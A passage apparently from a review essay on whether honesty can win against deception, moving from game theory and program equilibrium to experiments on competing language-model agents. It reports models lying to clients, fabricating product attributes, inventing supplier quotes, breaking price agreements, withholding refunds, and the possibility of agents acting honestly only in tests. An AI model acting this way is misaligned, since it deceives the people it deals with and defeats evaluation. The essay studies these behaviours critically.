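The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting a partner with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the losses of constrained agents to straightforward maximisers, which matter more when constrained agents are rare. If *a* is 2/3, *b* is 1/3 and half the population is constrained, the terms are 2 and 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. With the same payoffs, the required ratio changes with the constrained share as follows:

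| Share of agents that are constrained | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and constrained agents do better than cheats once they make up more than a third of the population. Below that share, selection removes them, and above it they spread. The first term is always greater than 1, because an agent gains more by exploiting a partner than by cooperating with one. Constrained agents therefore never do better than cheats if they mistake cheats for constrained agents as often as they recognise each other.

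Gauthier wanted to show that a rational person would choose to be constrained. Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument arguably fits only a single newcomer to a population that follows fixed rules, because two rational people who are both still choosing their dispositions can't take each other's as given. This is a serious objection to Gauthier's account of rational choice, but it weakens the argument about competition less. Selection acts on agents that already have their dispositions, so Franssen's population of rule-followers is the relevant case.

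### Honest people who can't hide it

Gauthier's condition does not explain why a person's disposition would be visible to others. The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, suggested that emotions reveal it. A blush can expose a lie, but a person known to blush has an advantage wherever others need to trust them. Feelings such as guilt also act as a commitment, because they make a person keep to a course that later looks unattractive.

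Frank's model, developed in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, accounts for the effort of judging other people. Suppose that two honest partners earn 4 each and two cheats earn 2 each, while a cheat who meets an unsuspecting honest person earns 6 and leaves the victim with 0. An honest person can give up 1 to inspect others closely enough to find an honest partner, and so earn 3. An honest person who deals with whoever comes along earns, on average, 4 multiplied by the proportion of honest people in the population.

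If fewer than three quarters of people are honest, checking whether a potential partner is honest is worth the effort. Honest people then pair with each other and earn 3, while cheats are left to pair with other cheats and earn 2, so honesty spreads. If more than three quarters are honest, checking is not worth the effort, so honest people stop. Cheats then earn 2 more than honest people, and cheating spreads. The population therefore settles at about three honest people to one cheat.

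The main objection is that selection should favour people who show the outward signs of honesty and cheat anyway. Frank accepted that imitators could evolve, but replied that signs such as blushing are hard to produce or suppress at will, and that selection would also improve people's ability to spot imitators. This makes imitation difficult, but it does not show whether imitators or the people trying to spot them would win. In the model, better imitation would raise the cost of judging others. If the cost rises from 1 to 1.5, the honest share settles at 62.5 per cent instead of 75. If it reaches 2, honest people who look closely earn no more than cheats, and honesty cannot recover once it becomes rare.

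Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested in 1993 whether people can predict who will cooperate. Small groups of strangers talked for half an hour and were free to make promises. Everyone then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the others, choosing in private, and predicted the others' choices. People cooperated in 74 per cent of their choices, and predictions of cooperation were right 81 per cent of the time. Predictions of cheating were right 57 per cent of the time, although only 26 per cent of choices were to cheat.

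These predictions were much better than chance, but they probably weren't good enough to satisfy Gauthier's condition. The figures imply that participants expected cooperation from 89 per cent of those who cooperated and about 60 per cent of those who cheated. If two cooperators judge each other independently, both are right about 79 per cent of the time. This makes *p*/*q* about 1.3, whereas the payoffs in the table require more than 2 even if nearly everyone is constrained. People who know each other well may judge better than strangers do after half an hour. The comparison is also rough, because a single choice in a game is an imperfect measure of a person's disposition.

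### Programs that read each other

A partner can learn much more from a computer program's code than from a face. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to play for it, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). With the usual payoffs, two copies earn 3 each, and a player who submits any other program against CliqueBot earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even though the programs meet only once. But adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make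 the other cheat, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Suppose that two companies each write a FairBot, in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof then goes as follows:

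1. The first program cooperates if it finds a proof of B. So if B is provable, A is true.
2. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, and by steps 1 and 2 both are true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, covers statements of this kind. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true provided it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.
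5. "A and B" is therefore provable. Each program finds the proof it needs, both cooperate, and each earns 3.

Löb's theorem guarantees that each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate, as long as they can search through long enough proofs. If the second company instead submits a program that always cheats, the first program finds no proof of cooperation, because a sound system doesn't prove false statements. The first program then cheats too, and the second company earns 1 instead of 3. The trust premium is again 2, without a court or a forfeit.

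FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could earn 5 by cheating that program. Barasz and colleagues consider this wasteful and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would cheat a program that always cheats. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but cheats programs that always cooperate. In this game, an agent known to be honest with everyone can therefore be exploited. The seller who delivers after the buyer has paid does not face this risk, because the buyer has no later chance to cheat.

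### When the code is a neural network

These results require one program to be able to prove things about another. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. Even if a company published them all, nobody would know how to prove from them that the model will be honest in a future negotiation. Running a copy of the model to see what it does does not work if each agent's choice depends on the other's, because each copy would have to run a copy of the other, and so on without end. Two agents could check that they use the same model, much as CliqueBot does, but a model's behaviour also depends on its owner's instructions.

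One way around this is to let the models write simple programs that play for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submit strategies as Python programs that can read their opponents' code. This makes the strategy readable, although the model that wrote it remains opaque. It could work for a deal that a program can carry out in full, such as releasing a payment when a file arrives, but it would not help a buyer check whether a watch case is really silicone. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models instead of formal proofs to interpret the code. This is more practical, but a language model can misjudge the code and be fooled by it, so FairBot's guarantee against exploitation no longer holds.

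Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analysed agents that can see only part of each other. They proved that if either player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the stable outcomes when players don't randomise are the same as in the ordinary game. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore cheat. Gauthier's condition implies the same result, because an agent cannot gain from constraint when cheats look just like constrained agents.

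Testing does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a company lets customers try its AI agent on 10,000 sample deals, all worth less than $1 million. The agent could be honest in every one of them and cheat in larger deals. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests can deter cheating only if the agent can't tell tests from real situations.

Partial information can still help. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that emerged when more successful programs became more common. Their theory concerns programs that reason by formal proof, so it is uncertain how far this applies to neural networks. There, much depends on whether the developer can offer evidence of honesty that a dishonest system could not match.

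## Do AI agents become more deceptive when they compete?

Artificial agents learned to keep information from their competitors before today's language models existed. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated groups of ten robots searching for food. A robot gained a point for each moment near the food and lost one for each moment near a poison source that looked the same from a distance. It could also flash a blue light. Robots that found food stayed there, so even random flashes led rivals to the spot, where only eight could feed at once. The researchers bred each generation from the best-scoring 20 per cent. After about 50 generations, the robots flashed less near the food than elsewhere, and after 500, 61.5 per cent never flashed near it. This was concealment more than deception, since a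 dark robot sends no false signal. The concealment stayed incomplete because robots responded less to the light as it became less informative, which reduced the disadvantage of flashing near food.

### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou asked whether language models start to mislead people when training rewards them only for winning over an audience. Their study appeared in October 2025, and in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. The prompts told them to stay faithful to the facts supplied. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the audiences.

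El and Zou trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each learned either from its winning texts alone or from those texts together with the audience's comments on them. The headline results are these:

| Task | Gain from training | Rise in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
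| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The two columns use different scales. A gain of 6.3 per cent means the trained model won 56.3 per cent of its contests with the untrained one. The rises in misconduct are relative to the starting rate, which was often low. The share of social media posts containing disinformation, for example, rose by 188.6 per cent, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent.

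The sales and election rows also combine results from different training runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales misrepresented products only 5.7 per cent more often than before. The 14.0 per cent rise in misrepresentation comes from another Llama model, which also learned from customers' comments and gained 5.9 points. The election row pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's rises in misconduct. Within the same training run, gains and misconduct still rise together in most cases, but the headline figures overstate how closely they are linked.

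Not every condition showed the effect. Llama's social media posts became more popular, while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8 per cent to 6.6 or 5.5, depending on the training method. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading under one method without selling better. El and Zou then repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This table gives the average change in each kind of misconduct across both models and both training methods.

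| Misconduct | Audience with life stories | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting products | +29% | +18% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | +25% | 0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71% | +9% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | +22% | −6% |

With the second audience, misconduct rose in 13 of 20 combinations of model, training method and behaviour, and fell in the other seven. But training increased sales by about 7 points with this audience, compared with 3 with the first, so winning more customers did not require a matching increase in lies.

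Misrepresentation of products rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, which makes it the most consistent result on deception. In five of the eight, though, the rise was smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches. The other measures are rather crude. The automated checker counted a campaign statement or post as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the source, such as a death toll of 80 where the article said at least 78. It also counted phrases such as "take back" as populism, which isn't deceptive. The study is good evidence that training on an audience's approval can increase false claims, but much weaker evidence that it usually does.

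### One round of self-revision

Agents can also adapt without retraining, by rewriting their own instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, published in March 2026, two agents bid for a contract in each of 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder has a private profile that lists its real costs and limits, but the client, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say.

In one scenario, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. A senior developer needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can truthfully promise everything the client wants. The client is instructed to consider whether each bidder promised to meet the requirements, so a false promise is likely to win.

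Six models took part. After a session, an agent reviewed what both bidders had said and who had won, then rewrote its strategy once. In half of the tests, the agents had explicit permission to misrepresent their profiles. In the other half, their instructions told them to highlight their strengths and did not mention deception. The last two columns show how often agents without explicit permission told at least one falsehood.

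| Model | Win rate, deception allowed: before | After | Win rate, deception not mentioned: before | After | Sessions with a falsehood, deception not mentioned: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 12% | 56% | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 24% | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 30% | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 46% | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 42% | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
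| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 46% | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |

Win rates rose at least fourfold for every model, but the models were already lying in more than 80 per cent of sessions before any revision. Revision made the lies more frequent within a session. When deception was not mentioned, the share of GPT-5's turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent. The study therefore shows that these models lie readily when a client can't check, and somewhat more after one round of revision, but it doesn't show that revision makes honest agents deceptive.

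Much of the rise in win rates may also come simply from the client awarding more contracts. If the client always picks one of two bidders, their win rates should add up to 100 per cent, as they do in the study's multi-round debates. The win rates before revision come from a test in which each bidder made a single pitch. With deception allowed, the first bidder won about 7 per cent of those contests on average and the second about 3 per cent, so neither won in nine out of ten. After revision, the best agent won 56 per cent and the rest won less than half, roughly what evenly matched bidders would get if one of them always won.

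The same test has another inconsistency, in its figures for GPT-5. When an agent speaks only once per session, the share of its turns that contain a falsehood must equal the share of its sessions that do, but the reported figures are 78 per cent of turns and 98 per cent of sessions.

### Is deception evolutionarily stable in the bidding test?

*Evolving Deception* concludes that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy. To test this, researchers would need to add a few honest bidders to a population in which nearly every bidder deceives. If every contest has a winner, deceivers win half of their contests against one another on average. Deception is therefore stable if the honest newcomers win less than half of their contests against deceivers, and honesty can spread if they win more than half.

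The experiment did not include such a population. One agent revised its strategy once, against an opponent that did not revise its own, and no agent copied a more successful one. A single step towards more lying may be the start of a trend, but it does not show where the trend would end.

The closest experiment to an invasion test had an ambiguous result. The researchers ran ten scenarios with three of the models and advised some agents to win without lying. With this advice, Gemini won every contract against unrevised rivals from a population that lied in most sessions. But about 40 per cent of its turns still contained a falsehood, and it made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised without any advice. The researchers interpret this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but their measure counts false claims.

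The better evidence for the paper's view comes from a test in which agents revised their strategy in one scenario and then used it in nine new ones. Agents with unrevised strategies won between 11 and 22 per cent of these. Gemini and Qwen won all nine when they had been encouraged to deceive while revising, whereas Qwen won 67 per cent when it had been advised to be honest. That gap is plausible because a bidder can make the same false promise to any client, but an honest pitch has to fit what the bidder can do.

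The researchers also asked agents to judge whether their own statements had been deceptive. Agents recognised all their lies after revising without advice or with advice to be honest. After being encouraged to deceive, Gemini recognised only 67 per cent of its lies and Qwen 70 per cent. This resembles the self-deception that Trivers described, but an agent that calls a false statement "bluffing" may have relabelled it without losing track of the facts.

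### Bargaining over groceries

Unlike a bidder's client, who has only promises to go on, a party to a bargain has some protection against a liar because it can refuse a bad price. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI buyers and sellers haggle over rice, soap and eight other cheap goods. Each agent had a price limit, and the buyer's maximum was always above the seller's minimum, so both could gain from a deal. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and an offer. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, the sale took place at the midpoint between the two offers. If they never agreed, both got nothing.

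The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without training them further. In some games both agents knew both limits, and in others only one did. Theory predicts that the informed agent will take most of the gain, for example by misleading the other about its own limit. The informed agents did mislead, and an AI judge gave them average scores between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), where 2 means withholding information without lying.

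Knowing more than the other side brought the informed agents no advantage. When both sides knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 48 per cent of the gain from the trade as a seller. When only the seller knew both, it got 29 per cent. If the seller will accept no less than $1 and the buyer will pay no more than $2, the price falls from $1.48 to $1.29. With all five models, the informed agent got less than half of the gain. The uninformed agents seem to have made ambitious demands, and the informed ones gave way.

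This finding doesn't show whether honesty would have done better, because the study had no honest informed agents. Comparing the models doesn't show this either, because each one bargained against a copy of itself. Whenever two copies made a deal, their shares added up to the whole gain and so averaged one half, whatever they said to each other. The models' average earnings differed by no more than 0.01 of the available gain, even though their honesty scores differed more.

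Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward was the agent's share of the gain, with no term for honesty. A trained buyer moved the price in its own favour by about 45 per cent of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. A trained seller moved the price by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the algorithm, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. Under one algorithm, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

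Training therefore made the agents both stronger and less honest, but their dishonesty may not be why they got stronger. In one example, the model's messages were nearly identical pleasantries before and after training, but its offers changed and went beyond what the other side could profitably accept. Tougher offers could explain most of the gain.

Training one model to play both buyer and seller against itself moved prices in the seller's favour. The agents also closed fewer deals, which lowered their combined gain by up to 14 per cent of the maximum. Sellers became less honest, yet buyers became slightly more trusting when neither side knew the other's limit.

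Evidence from a broader set of negotiations is less favourable to honest agents. In *PieArena* (2026), agents with a better reputation score than their opponents tended to get a smaller share of the value. The score came from an AI judge that did not know which model it was rating. A one-point lead in reputation was associated with a share about 23 percentage points smaller, but the actual differences in reputation were much smaller than one point, and a typical difference was associated with a loss of about 1.8 percentage points. This is a correlation, and agents that concede more may also seem more trustworthy.

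### Rival vending machines

Competitors who meet repeatedly have more ways to respond to a lie. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to make as much money as it can. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

In one Arena contest, the more honest model won. Claude Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers to bargain down its costs and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested for faulty goods. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices, refunded every customer and still made more money, though it also took part in price cartels. Because the two models also differ in business skill, the contest shows that a model can win without lying to suppliers or cheating customers, but not that it won because of its honesty.

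Later contests do not allow the same comparison, because every competitor deceived somebody. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol won three of four Arena games and finished with an average of $10,530, against $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Opus made up price histories when dealing with suppliers, Grok hid duplicate shipments, and Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

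Deception has also not risen steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using the deceptive negotiating tactics of earlier models. Claude Fable 5 used them again, falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. Both models faced much the same competition, so differences in how they were built and trained probably explain the change.

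In a set of games in July 2026, according to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15. After its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, but Opus matched that price the next day, so the lie gave Sol an advantage for about a day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus.

Over six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus had two rivals in each game, so it broke about one agreement per rival per game, which leaves open whether a rival it had cheated would trust it again. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That average comes from running a machine alone, so it doesn't show that breaking agreements was profitable. The researchers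 warned that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the test was not enough to rank them confidently by reliability.

### Could the deceived party refuse to deal again?

The designs differ most in what happens to the deceiver afterwards.

| Experiment | Who could be misled | Could they find out? | Could they refuse to deal again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitri and colleagues | Rival robots | Over generations, through selection | They could ignore the light, but could not single out a robot |
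| El and Zou | Simulated customers, voters and readers | No | No |
| *Evolving Deception* | The client | Only if the rival bidder exposed the lie | No |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | The other bargainer | Not after the game | They could refuse an offer, but kept no memory of past games |
| Andon Labs, Arena | Rival vendors | Yes, from prices and sales | Yes, within the same simulated year |

Buyers in Tang and colleagues' tool market started every question with a fresh session, so this study belongs with those in which nobody could refuse to deal with an agent that had lied. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which designs penalties for AI marketplaces, cites many studies in which agents behaved worse once honesty no longer earned the highest payoff. Most of the experiments above built in this conflict, because a lie could win a sale but could not lose a later one.

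Even the people who compared pitches for El and Zou only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and none of them received a watch case. El and Zou note that real users might penalise invented claims, which could reduce the misconduct.

In the nine new scenarios of the bidding test, Qwen won every contract with a deceptive strategy and 67 per cent with the strategy that aimed at honesty. To estimate how much repeat business would matter, suppose that each contract is worth the same and that, after each job, a client has probability *w* of rehiring a bidder that kept its promises and never rehires one that broke them. The deceptive bidder then wins 1 contract per client on average, and the honest one wins 0.67/(1 − *w*). The two are equal when *w* is about one third. If clients came back more often than that, the honest bidder would win more work, provided that it kept its promises,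 which the agents in the experiment often did not. A client who needed a shop in 14 days and got it in 21 would know that the bidder had broken its promise.

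## Do reputation systems and penalties make AI agents honest?

A buyer who discovers a broken promise can leave a bad rating or complain to the platform, and may also be able to claim any money the seller staked on the promise. Several recent simulations test whether AI sellers become more honest when buyers can respond in these ways.

### Ratings and warrants

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Each round, sellers chose what quality of goods to make and what quality to advertise, and buyers learned the true quality after paying. A high-quality item cost 4 to make, sold for 8 and was worth 12 to its buyer. A low-quality item cost 2, sold for 3 and was worth 4.

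In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, a seller could also back a claim with a warrant, which is money it forfeits if the claim proves false. The stake on a high-quality claim was 8. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim and received the stake if the claim was false.

| Seller makes | Seller advertises | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | 4 | 4 |
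| Low quality | Low quality | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality | High quality | 6 | −4 |
| Low quality | High quality, with a warrant that the buyer challenges | −2 | 3 |

A warrant meets the condition for honest signalling, because an honest seller gets its stake back and a liar may lose it. It also takes effect within a single sale, so a liar that is about to leave the market, or that can return under a new name, still loses the 8.

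If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, a warranted lie earns 6 − 8*p* per item on average, which is less than the 4 from an honest sale once *p* exceeds one quarter. But a seller with a budget of 18 per round can make nine low-quality items or only four high-quality ones. If the stakes do not come out of the same budget, a seller that lies about everything earns more than an honest one until buyers challenge just over half of its claims. A cheated buyer gains 7 by challenging, so buyers have good reason to challenge more often than that.

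Over five runs, warrants cut misdescribed sales from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from about 13 to 3 per cent of all sales. The sellers' combined profit rose from 1,234 to 1,625 and the buyers' combined gain from 776 to 1,485. Both sides could gain because an honest high-quality sale creates 8 units of value, while a deceptive one creates only 2. The fall in deception is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

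It is less clear whether the sellers were responding to losses. In both versions, buyers bought every item on offer, so bad ratings never lost a seller any business. Sellers could also have avoided challenges by lying without attaching a warrant. Lei and colleagues show that sellers in the ratings-only market would have earned the most, more than four times what they made, by lying about everything in every round. However, the sellers read in their instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers. The warrants may therefore have worked as much through what the sellers read in the rules as through any money they lost.

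### What the sellers planned and what they did

In the ratings-only market, the researchers also asked every seller hypothetical questions in every round. When told to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would be deleted, sellers always said they would switch to low quality. Asked whether they would take a new identity to clear their record, they said yes 63 per cent of the time.

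These figures come from answers to leading questions. The question about identities was worded as if each seller had collected many bad reviews through its own fraud, whether or not it had. When a third question offered the option "I plan to act dishonestly", sellers chose it only 16 per cent of the time.

The sellers' actions are better evidence. They took a new identity 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller, and their written reasoning shifted toward deception in the last three rounds. This shift did not occur with warrants.

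Lei and colleagues then opened a message channel between sellers and posted an announcement in it at the start of each run. The table shows the average number of misdescribed sales.

| Announcement | Ratings alone | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Loan repayment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |

The price war largely removed the effect of warrants on deception, though sellers and buyers still earned slightly more with warrants than without. The researchers suggest that a price war squeezes margins and makes honesty less attractive. But all prices in the market were fixed, so margins did not change, and sellers only read that competitors had cut their prices. The difference between 9.8 and 8.0 is well within its standard error of about 4.6, so five runs are too few to show whether warrants stopped working.

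The ratings-only results in the first column raise a more serious problem. Misdescribed sales were far less common in every run with an announcement than in those without one, perhaps because sellers could now exchange messages. This change in the set-up reduced deception at least as much as warrants did, so the results can't be used to predict how many lies a warrant would prevent elsewhere.

An earlier experiment by Swapneel Mehta, one of the co-authors, and others gives some independent support because its AI sellers faced human buyers. Lei and colleagues report that those sellers also advertised deceptively when the market had only ratings, and that warrants reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits.

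Warrants also need someone to decide whether a claim was false. In the simulation, a challenge always revealed the truth. If a real adjudicator wrongly upheld more than one in eight challenges against honest sellers, buyers would profit by challenging them too, since each challenge costs 1 and wins 8 if upheld.

### Penalties based on complaints

A seller's claims are often hard to check. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* proposes a penalty for a platform that sees only how many buyers complain. Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and some misled buyers never complain.

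Let *r* be a seller's reputation, from 0 (no stars) to 1 (five stars), and let *D* be its complaint rate. After each round, the platform reduces *r* by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

and otherwise lets it recover gradually. The number *c* sets the overall severity. The tolerance band τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives. In the simulation, about 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and τ is 7.5 per cent, so an honest seller normally loses nothing. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule but only 89 per cent of them when the researchers removed the band.

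The factor 1 + λ*r* makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because the researchers assume that buyers scrutinise them less and so complain less often about the same lie. With λ at 3.6, a five-star seller loses 4.6 times as much reputation as a seller with no stars for the same complaint rate. If *c* is 1 and 20 per cent of a seller's buyers complain, which is 12.5 points above the band, a five-star seller loses nearly three stars and a one-star seller loses about one. The harsher penalty would help with the problem that Cripps and colleagues studied, in which a well-established opportunist can cheat occasionally and lose almost nothing. However, the researchers assumed the value of λ and did not measure it.

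The researchers calculated that a perfectly rational cheat could use the band to mislead about 2 per cent of buyers without any penalty. They told AI sellers to exploit the band, but the sellers invented between 47 and 77 per cent of the attributes they added, and their reputations collapsed.

The researchers had first told four models to list only genuine attributes while competing with rival listings, and the models still fabricated attributes at rates of 63 to 80 per cent. But the prompts also contained conflicting instructions. One told the seller that its only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness, and another told it to "ignore generic disclaimers". The test therefore shows that models can disregard an honesty instruction when other instructions conflict with it, but not that AI sellers lie whenever they compete.

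To test whether the penalty changed behaviour, the researchers compared penalised sellers with others whose ratings stayed high whatever they claimed. The penalty alone made almost no difference. Penalised sellers kept inventing attributes even after seeing their ratings and sales fall.

Fabrication fell only when the software added a note to the seller's prompt after the seller's rating dropped. When the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 to 34 points for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A note of similar length about general working methods had no effect.

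*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* interprets this as self-interest because the note never mentions honesty. But the note tells the seller that a change to its listing hurt its sales and that it must not bring that change back. A seller could stop fabricating just by obeying. No seller with a protected rating received the same note, so the experiment can't distinguish obedience from self-interest. In either case, these sellers did not work out for themselves that lying was losing them customers.

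Such a penalty can still favour honesty through selection. A liar that never changes its behaviour gets a low rating and sells less, while honest sellers keep their customers. This depends on buyers avoiding low-rated sellers, a rule built into the simulation.

### Experts whose customers can't judge

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies customers who do not know which service they need, like the motorists in Ely and Välimäki's model. Four experts competed for four customers, and all eight were GPT-5.1 agents. Each customer had a small or a big problem with equal probability, and solving it was worth 10 to the customer. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved either kind. Customers who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

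In one-off markets without rules, experts with no stated objective, or told to maximise their own payoff, always chose the cheap treatment and the high price, and no customer hired them. When a rule required experts to solve the customer's problem, every customer took part, although these experts still overcharged where they could.

When the same agents met for sixteen rounds, the experts cut their prices until almost all customers bought, but the fraud continued. In some runs, customers could recognise an expert they had used before. With self-interested experts, this reduced the four customers' combined earnings over the sixteen rounds from 160 to 55, well below the 102 they would have earned if they had all stayed out. With experts that had no stated objective, it raised customers' earnings from 103 to 184. Customers mostly chose experts by price and kept returning to ones that had cheated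 them, so an expert had little to lose from a bad record.

The experts' instructions had a larger effect than reputation did. Experts told to care about fairness, or about the total payoff, rarely left a big problem unsolved, and their markets earned about 340 to 350 out of a possible 384. But the experts told to maximise the total payoff charged so little that they lost 60 over the sixteen rounds, and a business like that would not survive. All the experts in a market had the same instructions, so the simulation doesn't show whether honest experts would take customers from dishonest ones.

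A 2025 experiment by Erlei, cited by Erlei and Meub, did make this comparison, with human experts. Experts who cared about their customers outcompeted selfish ones by delegating their decisions to an AI agent with a visible objective. They succeeded because they could visibly commit to honesty.

### Do people learn to prefer a trustworthy AI?

People may respond to experience better than GPT-5.1 customers do. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to experience with 675 participants in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*. In each round, a human selector received 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received triple the amount and returned an amount it had decided beforehand. The selector could first ask both candidates a question. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates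 were GPT-4o agents.

The AI candidates returned about 19 of the 30 points on average, and the human ones about 11. Selectors who did not know that AI agents were taking part still chose the two kinds about equally often. By the last round they expected about 14 points from human candidates, who were returning about 10, apparently because they attributed some of the AI agents' generosity to people.

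In a second experiment, some groups saw labels identifying the AI candidates. In these groups, selectors gave human candidates 59 per cent of their investments in the first two rounds, but gave AI candidates 58 per cent in the last five. Without labels, the split stayed even. Both shifts only just reach statistical significance, with fifteen groups in each condition, but they fit the selectors' stated beliefs about the AI candidates, which grew more accurate.

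The label gave AI candidates a shared reputation. No selector met the same pair of candidates twice, so they could learn only what AI candidates were like in general. A dishonest AI agent with the same label would benefit from trust that others had earned, much as an edible butterfly benefits from looking like a toxic one.

The AI candidates won more trust but earned less than the human candidates. On these averages, a chosen AI candidate kept about 11 points and a chosen human about 18. For every 100 investments in the later rounds, AI candidates kept about 630 points in total and human candidates about 750. If developers copied whichever candidates earned most, the less generous ones would still spread. The experiment also measured generosity rather than truthfulness, since it did not test whether candidates kept their word.

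An earlier study found no such recovery. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, used a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal in which an algorithm posing as a person was better than people at getting human partners to cooperate. The team hoped that people who knew they were playing a bot would get past their distrust, but Talal Rahwan told Scientific American, "Sadly, we failed at this goal". Differences in the game, the AI or people's familiarity with AI could explain why the two studies disagree.

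### How far the results apply to deployed agents

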